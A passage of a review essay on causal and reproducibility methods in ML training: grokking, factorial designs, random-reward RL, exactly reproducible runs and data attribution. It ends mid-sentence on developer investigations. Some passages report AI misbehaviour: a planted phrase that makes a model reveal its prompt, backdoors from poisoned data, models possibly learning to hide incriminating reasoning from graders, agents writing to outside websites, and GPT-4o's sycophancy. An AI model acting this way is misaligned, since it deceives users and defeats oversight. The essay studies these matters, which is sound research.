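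Some of these interventions isolate the effect of rounding better than others. Changing the precision changes little else, but with 40% of the possible pairs, even 64-bit arithmetic did not lead to grokking. StableMax did lead to grokking on the same task, but besides avoiding rounding errors it changes the loss, and its gradients fade more slowly as the network becomes confident. Slow progress under the ordinary loss may matter as much as rounding. Lyu and colleagues estimated that grokking with cross-entropy and no decay would take around 10¹⁰⁰ steps of gradient descent, which would be impractical at any precision.

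That estimate comes from the review of earlier work in *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). Some runs without weight decay grok while their loss repeatedly spikes, and Thilak and colleagues had proposed these spikes, or "slingshots", as a cause of grokking. Liu, Cao and colleagues traced the spikes to the same rounding errors. The correct answer's gradient becomes zero, but the tiny gradients of the wrong answers remain. Because the gradients no longer cancel, the network's internal signals grow exponentially. Eventually the network becomes uncertain about some training examples again, and their gradients return. By then the Adam optimiser has greatly enlarged its steps to compensate for the tiny gradients, so it makes an update about 50 times the usual size. Computing only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic removed the spikes.

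In a modular division task, each spike coincided with a rise in test accuracy. Rounding errors may therefore stop learning in some runs and restart it in others. This is only a correlation, though, and an experiment could test it by using greater precision to prevent the spikes and checking whether accuracy still rises.

### Which explanations of grokking compete

Several of these explanations describe the same events at different levels. Nanda and colleagues describe the circuits that form and disappear, while Kumar and colleagues describe when the network's features begin to change. Kumar and colleagues suggest that lazy training produces the memorising solutions seen in earlier work, in which case both accounts can be true of the same run. Two theoretical papers from 2025 also connect weight decay to feature learning. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, it can trigger or speed up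 the change from lazy training to feature learning, and in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, it sets the rate at which features develop.

Large initial weights delay generalisation by making the network lazy, so initial weight size and laziness are steps in the same causal chain. Weight decay, StableMax and a squared-error loss on a shallow network are alternatives, because each can let a network that has memorised its data keep learning, at least in some settings. If two of them are present, removing one might have no effect.

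Researchers disagree about whether the weights have to shrink for grokking to occur. Kumar and colleagues and Prieto and colleagues both observed grokking while the weights grew, which refutes the general claim that they must shrink. These results don't refute Varma and colleagues' theory, because they argued that their ingredients are sufficient for grokking, not necessary. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal relationship between weight size and delayed generalisation as unclear.

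The cause of the delay is also disputed. Varma and colleagues attribute it to a general circuit that is slow to learn, and Prieto and colleagues to gradients that mostly scale up the scores. Removing those gradients eliminated the delay, which favours the second explanation unless removing them also made the model learn the general circuit faster. A factorial experiment could cross this intervention with weight decay, initial weight size and the choice between StableMax and the ordinary loss. With two settings for each factor and ten seeds per condition, that makes 16 conditions and 160 runs. Manir and Rupa's example run took about ten minutes on a laptop's graphics chip, so at that speed the experiment would take a little over a day.

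### Crossed experiments that leave gaps

Existing experiments often vary several things without covering every combination. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that networks trained on 30% of the possible modular addition pairs did not generalise without weight decay, but grokked with it. Networks trained on 90% of the pairs without weight decay found simple solutions from the beginning. More data can apparently substitute for weight decay. But the settings for these runs came from different earlier studies, so the runs may differ in more than the amount of data.

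Manir and Rupa compared activation functions, which determine how each neuron responds to its input, under two sets of training conditions. Under the first set, none of the five GELU runs grokked, compared with two of the five ReLU runs. Under the second, all five runs grokked with either function, and GELU was about four times faster. Manir and Rupa attribute the reversal to weight decay, which was too strong in the first set for GELU networks even to memorise the data. But the second set also had a higher learning rate and twice the width. To separate the effects of these three differences, they would have had to test all eight combinations of settings with three activation functions and five seeds, which would have taken 120 runs instead of 30.

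The same results undermine their conclusion that four-layer networks fail to grok unless something stabilises them. Their failing networks used the first set of conditions. Under the second set, ordinary four-layer networks grokked in all five runs with GELU, the same activation function as in the depth experiment.

An experiment can test every combination of its chosen causes and still leave most of its question unanswered. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) crossed seven strengths of weight decay with six versions of an arithmetic task and five seeds, for a total of 210 runs at each model size tested. The researchers wanted to predict the model size at which grokking begins, but they could compare their prediction with an observed onset in only 19 of the 42 combinations of task and weight decay. Six of those 19 came from a single strength of weight decay, and none came from the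 strongest. Their predictor added nothing to what could be predicted from the task and weight decay alone.

A theory can make a grid much more informative. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) analyses a simplified model of grokking in which the final approach to generalisation has a rate of roughly

ηλ / (1 − β)

where η is the learning rate, λ the weight decay and β the momentum. In all 36 combinations of three learning rates, three decays and four momentums, the measured rate matched the exact version of this formula to within 0.01%. The three settings interact on an additive scale but hardly at all on a multiplicative one, since doubling η doubles the rate whatever the others are. There is a further interaction with how the software applies weight decay. If it shrinks the weights directly instead of adding a penalty to the loss, the rate becomes about ηλ and momentum no longer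 matters. At a momentum of 0.95, that one implementation detail slows generalisation by a factor of about 20.

### Two pre-trained models and two instruction datasets

Full factorial experiments on large models are expensive, but researchers can reuse the costly stages. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* to find out where language models get their cognitive biases. These are systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people, such as preferring a treatment when it is described as having "90% survival" rather than "10% mortality".

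Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned two pre-trained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instructions with answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. OLMo's developers had fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, and T5's developers had used Flan. Itzhak and colleagues used three seeds for each combination, which gave twelve models, and scored them on 32 biases. Each score compares a model's answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to one containing a biasing element, such as an irrelevant number. Scores run from −1 to 1, and positive values indicate the bias that people show.

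To see which factor mattered more, they treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and asked how well the points grouped by pre-trained model or by dataset. If a model lies at an average distance a from its own group and b from the other group, its silhouette score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

The average was 0.104 when they grouped the models by pre-training and 0.028 when they grouped them by dataset, compared with 0.014 for random groups. Only the pre-training result was significant. When they used separate scores for each test scenario, the averages were 0.066 for pre-training and 0.034 for dataset, and both were significant.

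Pre-training therefore explains more of the pattern than the choice of dataset. But a score of 0.104 is close to zero on a scale that goes up to 1. Models with different pre-training were only about 12% further apart than models with the same pre-training, so the finding that pre-training matters most is compatible with a great deal of variation from other sources. The seed averages for individual biases are more revealing:

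| | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias (valid arguments) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Negativity bias | −0.20 | 0.28 | −0.19 | 0.09 |
| Mental accounting | −0.21 | 0.14 | 0.08 | −0.02 |

Belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable) depends almost entirely on the pre-trained model. Changing the model shifts the score by about 0.3 on average, while changing the dataset shifts it by less than 0.01. Negativity bias (giving bad news too much weight) depends more on the dataset. For mental accounting (treating money differently according to arbitrary categories), Tulu-2 gives a lower score than Flan in OLMo but a higher one in T5. This looks like an interaction between model and dataset. It is about 2.5 standard errors from zero, but chance alone could easily produce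 one such result among 32 biases.

Chance also has large effects on single models. Three T5 models fine-tuned on Flan scored 0.34, −0.37 and −0.51 on the endowment effect, the tendency to overvalue what one already owns. All three scored 0.51 on a general knowledge test. A developer who trained only one of them could have reported a strong bias in either direction.

Even belief bias seems to depend on fine-tuning as well as pre-training. Before fine-tuning, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03, neither significantly different from zero. The versions fine-tuned by their developers scored −0.32 for OLMo and 0.50 for T5. Pre-training seems to determine the direction in which fine-tuning moves the bias, but the models show little bias before fine-tuning. An experiment that crosses two datasets measures the effect of choosing one dataset over the other, but does not measure the effect of fine-tuning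 itself.

The comparison may also understate the influence of the data. To save money, Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The framing effect results give reason for caution, because OLMo and T5 appear to differ greatly in the table, but the developers' fully fine-tuned versions scored 0.35 and 0.44. The general pattern held in a check on six fully fine-tuned versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, which also grouped by pre-trained model.

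"Pre-training" here also includes architecture and size, since OLMo and T5 differ in both as well as in their data. The twelve models include three fine-tuning seeds per condition but only one pre-training run each of OLMo and T5, so part of the difference between the two could be due to the pre-training seed.

### Improvement from random rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics using reinforcement learning with randomly assigned rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable rewards, reports that the model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Correct rewards therefore added only 7.7 points to the gain from random ones, but a researcher who had tested only correct rewards could have credited them with the whole improvement. Llama and OLMo2 models improved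 little under random rewards or got worse, so the effect of random rewards depended on the model.

It is puzzling that random rewards have any consistent effect. A typical update makes an answer more likely if its reward r is above the group's average r̄, and less likely if it is below. If the rewards have nothing to do with the answers, the average update is

E[(r − r̄) · ∇log π(answer)] = 0

where π is the probability the model gives to the answer. Random rewards would then contribute only drift. Some runs might improve and others get worse, but the average over many seeds should hardly move.

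Shao and colleagues' explanation relies on clipping, which limits how much one round of updates can change a probability. If the limit is 20%, an answer with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while the limit for an answer with a probability of 0.9 is 1.08, which no probability can reach. Clipping can therefore favour what the model already tends to do. Qwen tends to reason in the style of computer code, which works well for mathematics, so strengthening that habit would raise its score. In this account, the gain depends on both the pre-trained habit and the update rule, and a model with a less useful habit would not benefit.

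Others suspect that the model's training data contained the test questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could fill in the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards make Qwen retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

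A third view is that the gains come from the strength of the starting model. Its supporters argue that the bias from clipping is too small to matter, and report gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are. It also argues that its training questions do not appear among Qwen's listed sources. This makes it less likely that the model had memorised the training questions, but it could still have memorised the test questions.

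*Checking the Checkers* describes the dispute as unresolved because the experiments differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Some of the explanations can also be true together. Memorised questions could account for much of the gain on MATH-500 while a useful habit accounts for gains elsewhere. The explanations conflict only over how much of a particular gain each accounts for.

A later experiment removed the mathematical questions from training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens. When the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy on separate test questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The result differed sharply when the model saw only the random tokens. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Training can therefore bring out an ability without real questions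 that the model could have memorised, provided the prompt elicits the right kind of behaviour. Memorised test questions could still inflate the final scores.

The same researchers also trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints on identical answers with identical random rewards, and one changed much more than the other. Since the training signal was the same, the difference must come from the checkpoints themselves. This may explain why earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether models outside the Qwen family improve.

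A cleaner test would cross random and correct rewards with clipping on and off. With three pre-trained models and five seeds per combination, that takes 60 training runs. Testing every model on questions written before and after its release would add another factor without extra training.

Crossing whole stages of training also takes less compute than the number of conditions suggests. Two versions each of pre-training, mid-training (a shorter stage on selected data) and reinforcement learning produce eight final models. Because the models can share their early stages, this requires only two pre-training runs, four mid-training runs and eight reinforcement learning runs. Sharing runs has the same drawback here as in the study of cognitive biases. With only one run of each kind of pre-training, researchers cannot distinguish the effect of the pre-training data from the effect of the pre-training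 seed, however many times they repeat the later stages.

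## What reproducible training runs make it possible to test

Researchers could separate the effect of the pre-training data from that of the seed by training again on different data with the same random choices. This requires a run they can repeat exactly, and most published runs cannot be repeated exactly.

### Published recipes, recurring results and identical weights

Training can be "reproducible" in three senses. The developers may have published the data, code and settings needed to repeat the procedure. The results may be statistically reproducible, meaning that models trained with different seeds behave similarly on average and vary by similar amounts. Or the run may be exactly reproducible, meaning that repeating it gives the same weights, bit for bit. Publishing the data, code and settings guarantees neither statistical nor exact reproducibility. If the result of an exactly reproducible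 run is a fluke, repeating the run will produce the same result.

Pythia, OLMo and Marin are language model projects that release their weights, training data and recipe. Pythia also has a ten-seed collection by van der Wal and colleagues, which lets researchers check whether a result recurs across seeds. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, commend Marin for openly documenting its recipes and other details of its runs.

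OLMo's release is detailed enough for outsiders to train on the data in the original order. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained OLMo-2-1B after changing 1.8% of the training text. The loss in their run rose and fell at nearly the same points as in the original, because both runs used the rest of the text in the same order.

But Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, point out that someone who follows any of these recipes faithfully will still end up with slightly different weights. Their company, Gensyn, trained Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, so that others could reproduce each step exactly. It released the data, the training code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and software for repeating any step and comparing the result.

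### Why the same recipe gives different weights

The rounding errors that can stall grokking also make the result of a sum depend on its order. In the 32-bit format,

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

The 1 disappears from the first sum because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. Training involves a huge number of long sums, and a graphics chip (GPU) splits each one among thousands of parallel threads. The order in which the GPU combines the partial sums depends on the chip and sometimes on which thread finishes first.

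*Hawkeye* (2026) distinguishes software from hardware as sources of these differences. Two software versions may add the same numbers in different orders. Two chips may handle the same calculation differently because their specialised matrix units use different internal formats. Even a × b + c can give different results, since some instructions round only once, at the end, while others also round after the multiplication.

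Training runs that use the same seed can still differ. Different kinds of chip can generate different random numbers from the same seed, and ordinary data-loading software often changes the order of the batches when developers add or remove a machine. In 2020, *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* reported that results sometimes differed between software versions and between GPUs and CPUs, even after the researchers had set three separate seeds.

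Tiny differences can grow during training. Suppose that rounding changes a weight by one part in ten million, and that each step enlarges the difference by 1%. The difference becomes as large as the weight itself after

ln(10⁷) / ln(1.01) ≈ 1,620 steps

The growth rate is invented, but the one-bit change to the starting weights in Jordan's review showed that the effect is real. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that models trained on different types of GPU can have similar accuracy but make very different predictions.

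Hardware can also affect the analysis of a finished model. Liu and Chen reran one of their GPT-2 experiments with the same code on a different GPU. Several scores for detecting interventions that worked by the wrong route changed by up to 0.21, almost half the distance between guessing and a perfect score. The DAS search for directions in GPT-2's activations had given different results, even though they had not retrained the model. They therefore rely only on averages over many configurations. A gap of 0.2 between two detection methods would mean little if researchers had tested each method only once, on different machines.

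### What exactness costs

Repeating a run on the same machines is easier than repeating it on different ones. PyTorch, the most common software for training, has a deterministic mode that uses operations with repeatable results and stops with an error if no such operation is available. But *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that PyTorch guarantees repeatable results only for one release on one platform. The paper also reports Intel's warning that forcing a fixed code path in its mathematics library can more than halve the library's speed. It adds that DeepSeek made the whole training system for its V4 model deterministic. A developer can therefore repeat a run exactly in-house even if no outsider could reproduce it.

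To make Open-1B reproducible on other hardware, Gensyn wrote its own library of mathematical operations, which performs every sum in a fixed order and follows the same rounding rules on every chip. The library calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the number does not depend on how the chip divides the work. The training text is one sequence of numbered windows. Adding a machine changes which machine processes a given window, but not what the window contains or when the model trains on it.

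Training took 27.8 days on 48 high-end GPUs. On that cluster, the system could process about 217,000 tokens per second, while ordinary optimised PyTorch could process 1,136,000, or 5.2 times as many. This comparison understates how much exact reproducibility slows training, because Open-1B used 8-bit whole numbers for much of its arithmetic, which is faster than the 16-bit format in the PyTorch version. When both used 16 bits, PyTorch was almost nine times as fast. These are the company's own measurements, and Donaghy and colleagues expect to reduce the overhead.

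For the price of two exact runs, one with an ingredient and one without, a developer could train about ten ordinary models, five of each. The ordinary models would give a better estimate of the ingredient's average effect. Exact runs are worth the extra cost if the question is about one particular model.

Reproducible training runs also let outsiders check what went into a model. One consumer machine could not replay all of Open-1B's training, but it can replay any single step, so many people could divide the checking between them. A few poisoned documents can give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers. If every step matches the published data, outsiders can rule out undisclosed documents as the cause of a behaviour without any retraining.

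### Counterfactual runs and branches

A counterfactual run repeats training with one thing changed and everything else held fixed, but "everything else" can be hard to define. Open-1B's software joins documents end to end and cuts the result into windows of 4,097 tokens. Deleting one document near the beginning would shift the starting points of the windows after it, so the model would see differently arranged text for the rest of training. The comparison would mix the effect of the document with the effect of this rearrangement.

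One alternative is to leave the document in place but give it no weight in the loss. Another is to replace it with a different text of the same length, but then the result also depends on the replacement. These are different counterfactuals, and there is no reason to expect them to give the same answer.

Researchers can save computation by branching from a checkpoint instead of starting again. They load the checkpoint and continue training twice, once as before and once with the change. To repeat the original path, they need the weights, the optimiser's running averages, the position in the data and the state of the random number generator. A branch from step 70,000 of Open-1B's 80,957 steps would repeat less than 14% of the steps. It would show what a change at that point does, but not whether the same change would have mattered earlier.

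Biologists have wanted to rerun evolution too. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life and playing it again to see whether anything like the present world would result. Richard Lenski came closer with an experiment he started in 1988, in which twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* evolve separately from a common ancestor. His team regularly freezes samples, which it can later revive and let evolve again.

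After more than 30,000 generations, one population of E. coli evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen. When the team restarted that population from samples frozen at different times, the ability evolved again, but only from the later samples. An earlier change had apparently made the ability easier to evolve. Machine learning researchers can run the same kind of test by continuing training from successive checkpoints with new seeds to find when a behaviour becomes likely.

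Lenski's team cannot make the same mutations happen again in the same order. Restarting a population therefore shows what could have happened from that point, but not what would have happened to the original population if one thing had been different. With an exactly reproducible training run, researchers can change one thing and see what would have happened, because the computer can generate the same random numbers again.

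### When the average and the single run disagree

The effect of a change on one run can even have the opposite sign from its average effect. Suppose that researchers train a model with and without a set of French fine-tuning examples, using the same five seeds each time. These are the invented shares of English prompts that each model answers in French:

| Seed | With the examples | Without them | Effect, in points |
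|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 20% | +22 |
| 2 | 38% | 15% | +23 |
| 3 | 20% | 35% | −15 |
| 4 | 45% | 18% | +27 |
| 5 | 40% | 17% | +23 |
| Average | 37% | 21% | +16 |

Averaged across seeds, the examples raised the rate of answering in French by 16 points, but they lowered it by 15 points in the model from seed 3. If the developer released that model, the average would still be the right figure for deciding whether to use the examples in future models, but it would not explain the released model's behaviour.

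Sharing a seed can also make the average easier to estimate. If the results for each seed have a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between the paired results is ρ, the difference has a standard deviation of

σ · √(2(1 − ρ))

If each run's result has a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two paired results has a standard deviation of 14 points when they are uncorrelated and 4.5 points when their correlation is 0.9. Runs that branch late share more of their training, so their results should usually be more closely correlated.

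If training magnifies small changes, a shared seed may help very little, and the effect on a single run is harder to interpret. Removing the French examples might have changed seed 3's result only because any change at that point would have altered the rest of training. Removing some German examples might have had the same effect.

Researchers can check for this with placebo changes, such as removing equally large sets of unrelated examples. If twenty such removals each raised or lowered the French rate by about 15 points, the French examples would be no better an explanation than the unrelated ones. They would still have affected this run, but possibly not because they were in French.

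### Data attribution for one fixed run

Training thousands of counterfactual models would show how much each training example mattered, but it would cost far too much. Data attribution methods try to predict the results instead. An influence function measures how a model's output would respond to a very small change in the weight of one training example. (This weight says how much the example counts in the loss, and is different from the weights inside the network.) If f(w) is the output after training with example weights w, and all of those weights are originally 1, the prediction for other weights is

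f(w) ≈ f(1) + Σ gᵢ · (wᵢ − 1)

where gᵢ is the influence of example i. Setting wᵢ to 0 predicts the result of removing it.

gᵢ has an exact formula for simple models such as linear regression. Researchers have had to approximate gᵢ for neural networks, and König and colleagues warn that the assumptions behind these approximations fail for the largest models.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced datamodels in 2022. They train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a function that predicts a model's output from the subset it was trained on. Because each model is also trained with a different random seed, the function estimates the data's average effect across seeds.

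Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, show why this cannot fully explain a particular model. The expected squared error of any prediction f̂ is

(f̂ − average of f)² + variance of f across seeds

A better method can reduce the error in predicting the average across seeds, but not the variation between seeds. If the French rate varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points, even a perfect prediction of the average will typically be about 10 points off for a single run.

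The MAGIC method fixes the model's starting weights and the data order, so the second term is zero. It then works backwards from the finished model through every training step to calculate how the weight given to each training example affected the result. This gives the exact influence function for that run. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes that this one calculation produces a prediction for every subset of the data.

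Ilyas and Engstrom tested the predictions by retraining a CIFAR-10 image classifier many times, each time leaving out a different random 1% of the data. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. When they fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. Neither experiment involved pre-training a large language model.

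MAGIC has to repeat its calculation for every output it explains, and each calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training. It also requires smooth training, in which doubling a small change to an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Standard training is often not smooth. One remedy is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but then MAGIC cannot attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

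### What linear attribution misses

MAGIC's prediction adds up a separate term for each example, so it cannot represent interactions between them. Take the earlier French rates of 5%, 10%, 12% and 40%. If a and b are the weights of the two ingredients, the simplest formula that fits these rates is

f = 5 + 5a + 7b + 23ab

With both weights at 1, the influence of A is 28 percentage points and that of B is 30, which correctly predicts the result of removing either one alone. Adding the two influences predicts a rate of 40 − 58, or −18%, if both are removed, but the actual rate is 5%. If the rate is instead 5% with neither A nor B and 40% with either or both, both influences are zero, so the method predicts that removing both will leave the rate at 40%, when it would fall to 5%.

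The influence of A includes its interaction with B, because the calculation starts from a model trained on both, but it doesn't measure how A's influence would change if B were absent. A linear datamodel has a similar problem. If each ingredient is independently included in half of the random subsets, the datamodel gives A an effect of 16.5 points, the same as its Shapley share. This differs from MAGIC's 28 even with no randomness from seeds, because the datamodel averages over training sets while MAGIC describes small changes to one.

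A test that removes a random 1% of the data would rarely reveal the problem in a case like this, because any given pair of examples would be missing together from only about 1 in 10,000 of the subsets. Ilyas and Engstrom found that predictions got worse as they removed more data, up to 20%, and they attribute this to the linear approximation. If a whole category of examples were removed, the predictions might be less accurate than the correlation of 0.96 suggests.

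### Comparing items within a run

Some questions require only one run, because that run already treats similar items differently, for instance by including some documents and not others. König and colleagues describe two studies by Pietro Lesci and colleagues that use such comparisons.

The earlier one, *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), uses difference-in-differences to measure how training on a document changes the model's behaviour towards it. Suppose that the average loss on a group of documents falls from 3.0 to 2.6 over the period when the model trains on them, while the loss on documents it has not seen falls from 3.1 to 2.9. The estimated effect is

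(2.6 − 3.0) − (2.9 − 3.1) = −0.2

Subtracting the second change removes the general improvement the model would have made anyway. The groups' losses may start at different levels, but the method assumes that they would have changed by the same amount if the model had trained on neither group.

The later study, *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025), tests whether giving a piece of a word its own token changes how the model treats it. Comparing all the pieces that have their own tokens with all those that don't would be misleading, since developers choose the vocabulary partly by how common each piece is. But the size of the vocabulary is somewhat arbitrary. If it has 32,000 entries, the pieces ranked just before and just after the cutoff should be very similar, except that only those before it have their own tokens. The study uses a regression discontinuity design, which compares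 these two groups. The resulting estimate applies to pieces near the cutoff and may not apply to very common ones.

Both designs estimate averages, so neither measures how strongly the model memorised a particular document. They also assume that treating one item does not affect the others, which is doubtful when every item changes the same network. In the example above, suppose training on the first group accounted for 0.05 of the fall in loss on the unseen documents. Without that training, the loss on those documents would have fallen by only 0.15, so the full effect on the first group is −0.25, not −0.2. König and colleagues consider interference of this kind a central threat to single-run studies and say that it has received little discussion.

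### Ten experiments in one run

Bordt and Pawelczyk, who co-wrote that critique, had proposed a single-run method. They ran ten experiments at once while training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, and repeated the set at three other model sizes. They measured a separate outcome for each experiment. In one, they added answers to benchmark questions to the training data and measured how far this inflated the model's scores. In another, they planted a phrase that would make the model reveal its prompt.

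They call a set of experiments independent if, for each experiment i and every set T of the others,

outcome of i when only i is present ~ outcome of i when i and T are present

where "~" means that the two have the same probability distribution. With ten experiments, each one has 512 possible sets of others, including the empty one. Checking the definition fully would mean training models under all 1,024 combinations, which is the factorial experiment that the method is meant to avoid.

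The researchers' other test, which needs less compute, starts from a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B. They continue training briefly with data from one experiment, making up about 1% of the text, and measure the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeat this for each experiment and then for all of them together. To check the method, they applied it to benchmarks they expected to be related. Training on the answers to the easier version of a science test raised scores on the harder version by 6.2 points. Their own experiments had small effects on each other's outcomes, and these were not statistically significant. The test was unsuitable for one of the ten experiments, which concerned text that the model completes word for word without having seen it.

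The separate tests do not quite match the definition. They measure experiment j's effect on outcome i when experiment i is absent, so they would miss a case where j has no effect alone but doubles the effect of i. The test with all the experiments present could catch this, unless another experiment cancelled it. That test also covers only a brief period late in training, so it could miss dependence that develops over a full run.

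Other evidence supports the method. The team repeated five earlier studies within its run and found the same patterns. Scores were inflated by about one point when the model saw the benchmark answers 4 times, and by 19 points when it saw them 144 times. These increases were smaller than in the earlier work, so the agreement is stronger evidence against large interference than against modest interference. On 10,000 questions unrelated to the experiments, the model scored 55.15%, compared with 55.51% for the original OLMo model.

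Bordt and Pawelczyk advise against combining experiments that change much of the data or target similar behaviours. The French pre-training text and fine-tuning examples would be a poor choice for this method because both affect the same outcome. A single run with both would show a rise of 35 points, but not how much of it depended on their combination.

### Small models and fine-tuning as substitutes

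When researchers cannot afford to repeat a large model's training, they often train a smaller model or fine-tune the finished one. König and colleagues assess these substitutes by four kinds of validity. Statistical validity means there are enough data for a reliable estimate. Internal validity means the estimate reflects a real causal effect, and external validity means the effect also holds for the training recipe of interest. Construct validity means the researchers changed and measured what they set out to study.

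Experiments on small models can have excellent internal validity, since researchers can run proper controls and many seeds, but their external validity is less certain. DeepSeek's developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. But conclusions about which data to use may not hold when other training settings change. Bordt and Pawelczyk's run contained a small amount of synthetic mathematics, and the resulting reasoning ability appeared only in models with at least 546 million parameters. Someone who had trained only their smallest model, with 179 million parameters, could have concluded that the mathematics had no effect.

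Fine-tuning experiments can use a large model, but they change how it is trained, so they may not measure the effects of pre-training (a threat to construct validity). In pre-training, a model is usually trained on a document once and may forget it over the following months. In many privacy studies, researchers instead fine-tune a finished model on the same documents several times, which makes it memorize them much better. König and colleagues conclude that such experiments overestimate how much private text a model would leak after pre-training, an error that an exact rerun of the fine-tuning would reproduce.

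### What one exact difference leaves open

If two training runs share every random choice and arithmetic operation except for one change, any difference between them must come from that change rather than from chance. But the change may have had its effect only in combination with something both runs shared, so it may have no such effect under another recipe.

Open-1B's development provides an example, although Donaghy and colleagues do not present it as a pair of exact replays. In an early version, the gradients in the first part of the network became enormous after about 2,000 steps. The team changed one component at a time. Changing the attention code, the order of summation, the data sampler or the learning rate did not help, but replacing the layers that stored weights as 8-bit whole numbers eliminated the problem. They concluded that rounding the weights was the cause.

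Their explanation involves both the rounding and the optimiser. The system was learning how coarsely to round, and the AdamW optimiser makes fairly large updates even when gradients are small. Over thousands of steps, small but consistent gradients made the rounding so coarse that the information in the weights was lost. The team fixed this by recalculating the coarseness from the current weights at every step, which kept the 8-bit layers and added only about 2% to the time per step. A different optimiser might also have prevented the problem, but they did not report testing one.

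Other developers normally use this form of learned rounding in fine-tuning, which takes fewer steps and changes the weights less. Donaghy and colleagues suggest that this is why nobody had reported the failure before. An exact replay of their run would reproduce the instability every time, but a developer who used the same rounding in a short fine-tuning run might never see it.

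## Evidence from developers' investigations of deployed models

Gensyn found the source of Open-1B's instability by changing one component at a time. Developers of commercial models could investigate unwanted behaviour the same way, but their published accounts rarely describe such experiments and rely mostly on records that only the developer has.

### What developers can see and what they publish

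A developer can look up the reward each reply received in training, search the fine-tuning data, and count how often a phrase occurs in real conversations. OpenAI also uses models to search past conversations for places where the user's mood worsened, and to assess whether misbehaviour by ChatGPT caused the change. It searches only conversations from users whose settings allow this. Outsiders usually have only the finished model, so they can count how often it mentions goblins but can't check whether a reward favoured those mentions.

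In its accounts of sycophancy in GPT-4o and of the goblins, OpenAI mentions no retraining with one ingredient removed and no comparison across seeds, and it includes little raw data. In another investigation, OpenAI reran some training after finding that some of the models that score answers during reinforcement learning could see the trained model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. This might teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI reran training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its measure of how well the reasoning reveals misbehaviour. It did not rerun training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

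Redwood Research mostly agreed that the damage was probably small, but noted that OpenAI's measurements could have missed a rare effect. The faulty scorer graded 1.5% of the attempts that GPT-5.4 Thinking made in training. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of those and lost reward for it, that would be only 15 attempts in every million, but it might still teach the model not to mention such goals if the total number of attempts was large enough. OpenAI left out the scale of the training because it is commercially sensitive.

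Developers also choose which cases to publish. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), independent researchers found about 17,000 posts on an old wiki, and OpenAI then acknowledged an episode it had not disclosed, in which its agents had written to outside websites. If developers are more likely to publish when they have found a clear cause, single causes will seem more common than they are.

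### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

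A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a more complicated explanation. The update had combined changes to the use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to making the model sycophantic when they were combined. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

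An invented example shows how changes that seem harmless alone could do this. Suppose the main reward scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, while new reward signals score the flattering reply 3 points higher. If the new signals make up a share v of the total reward, the candid reply leads by

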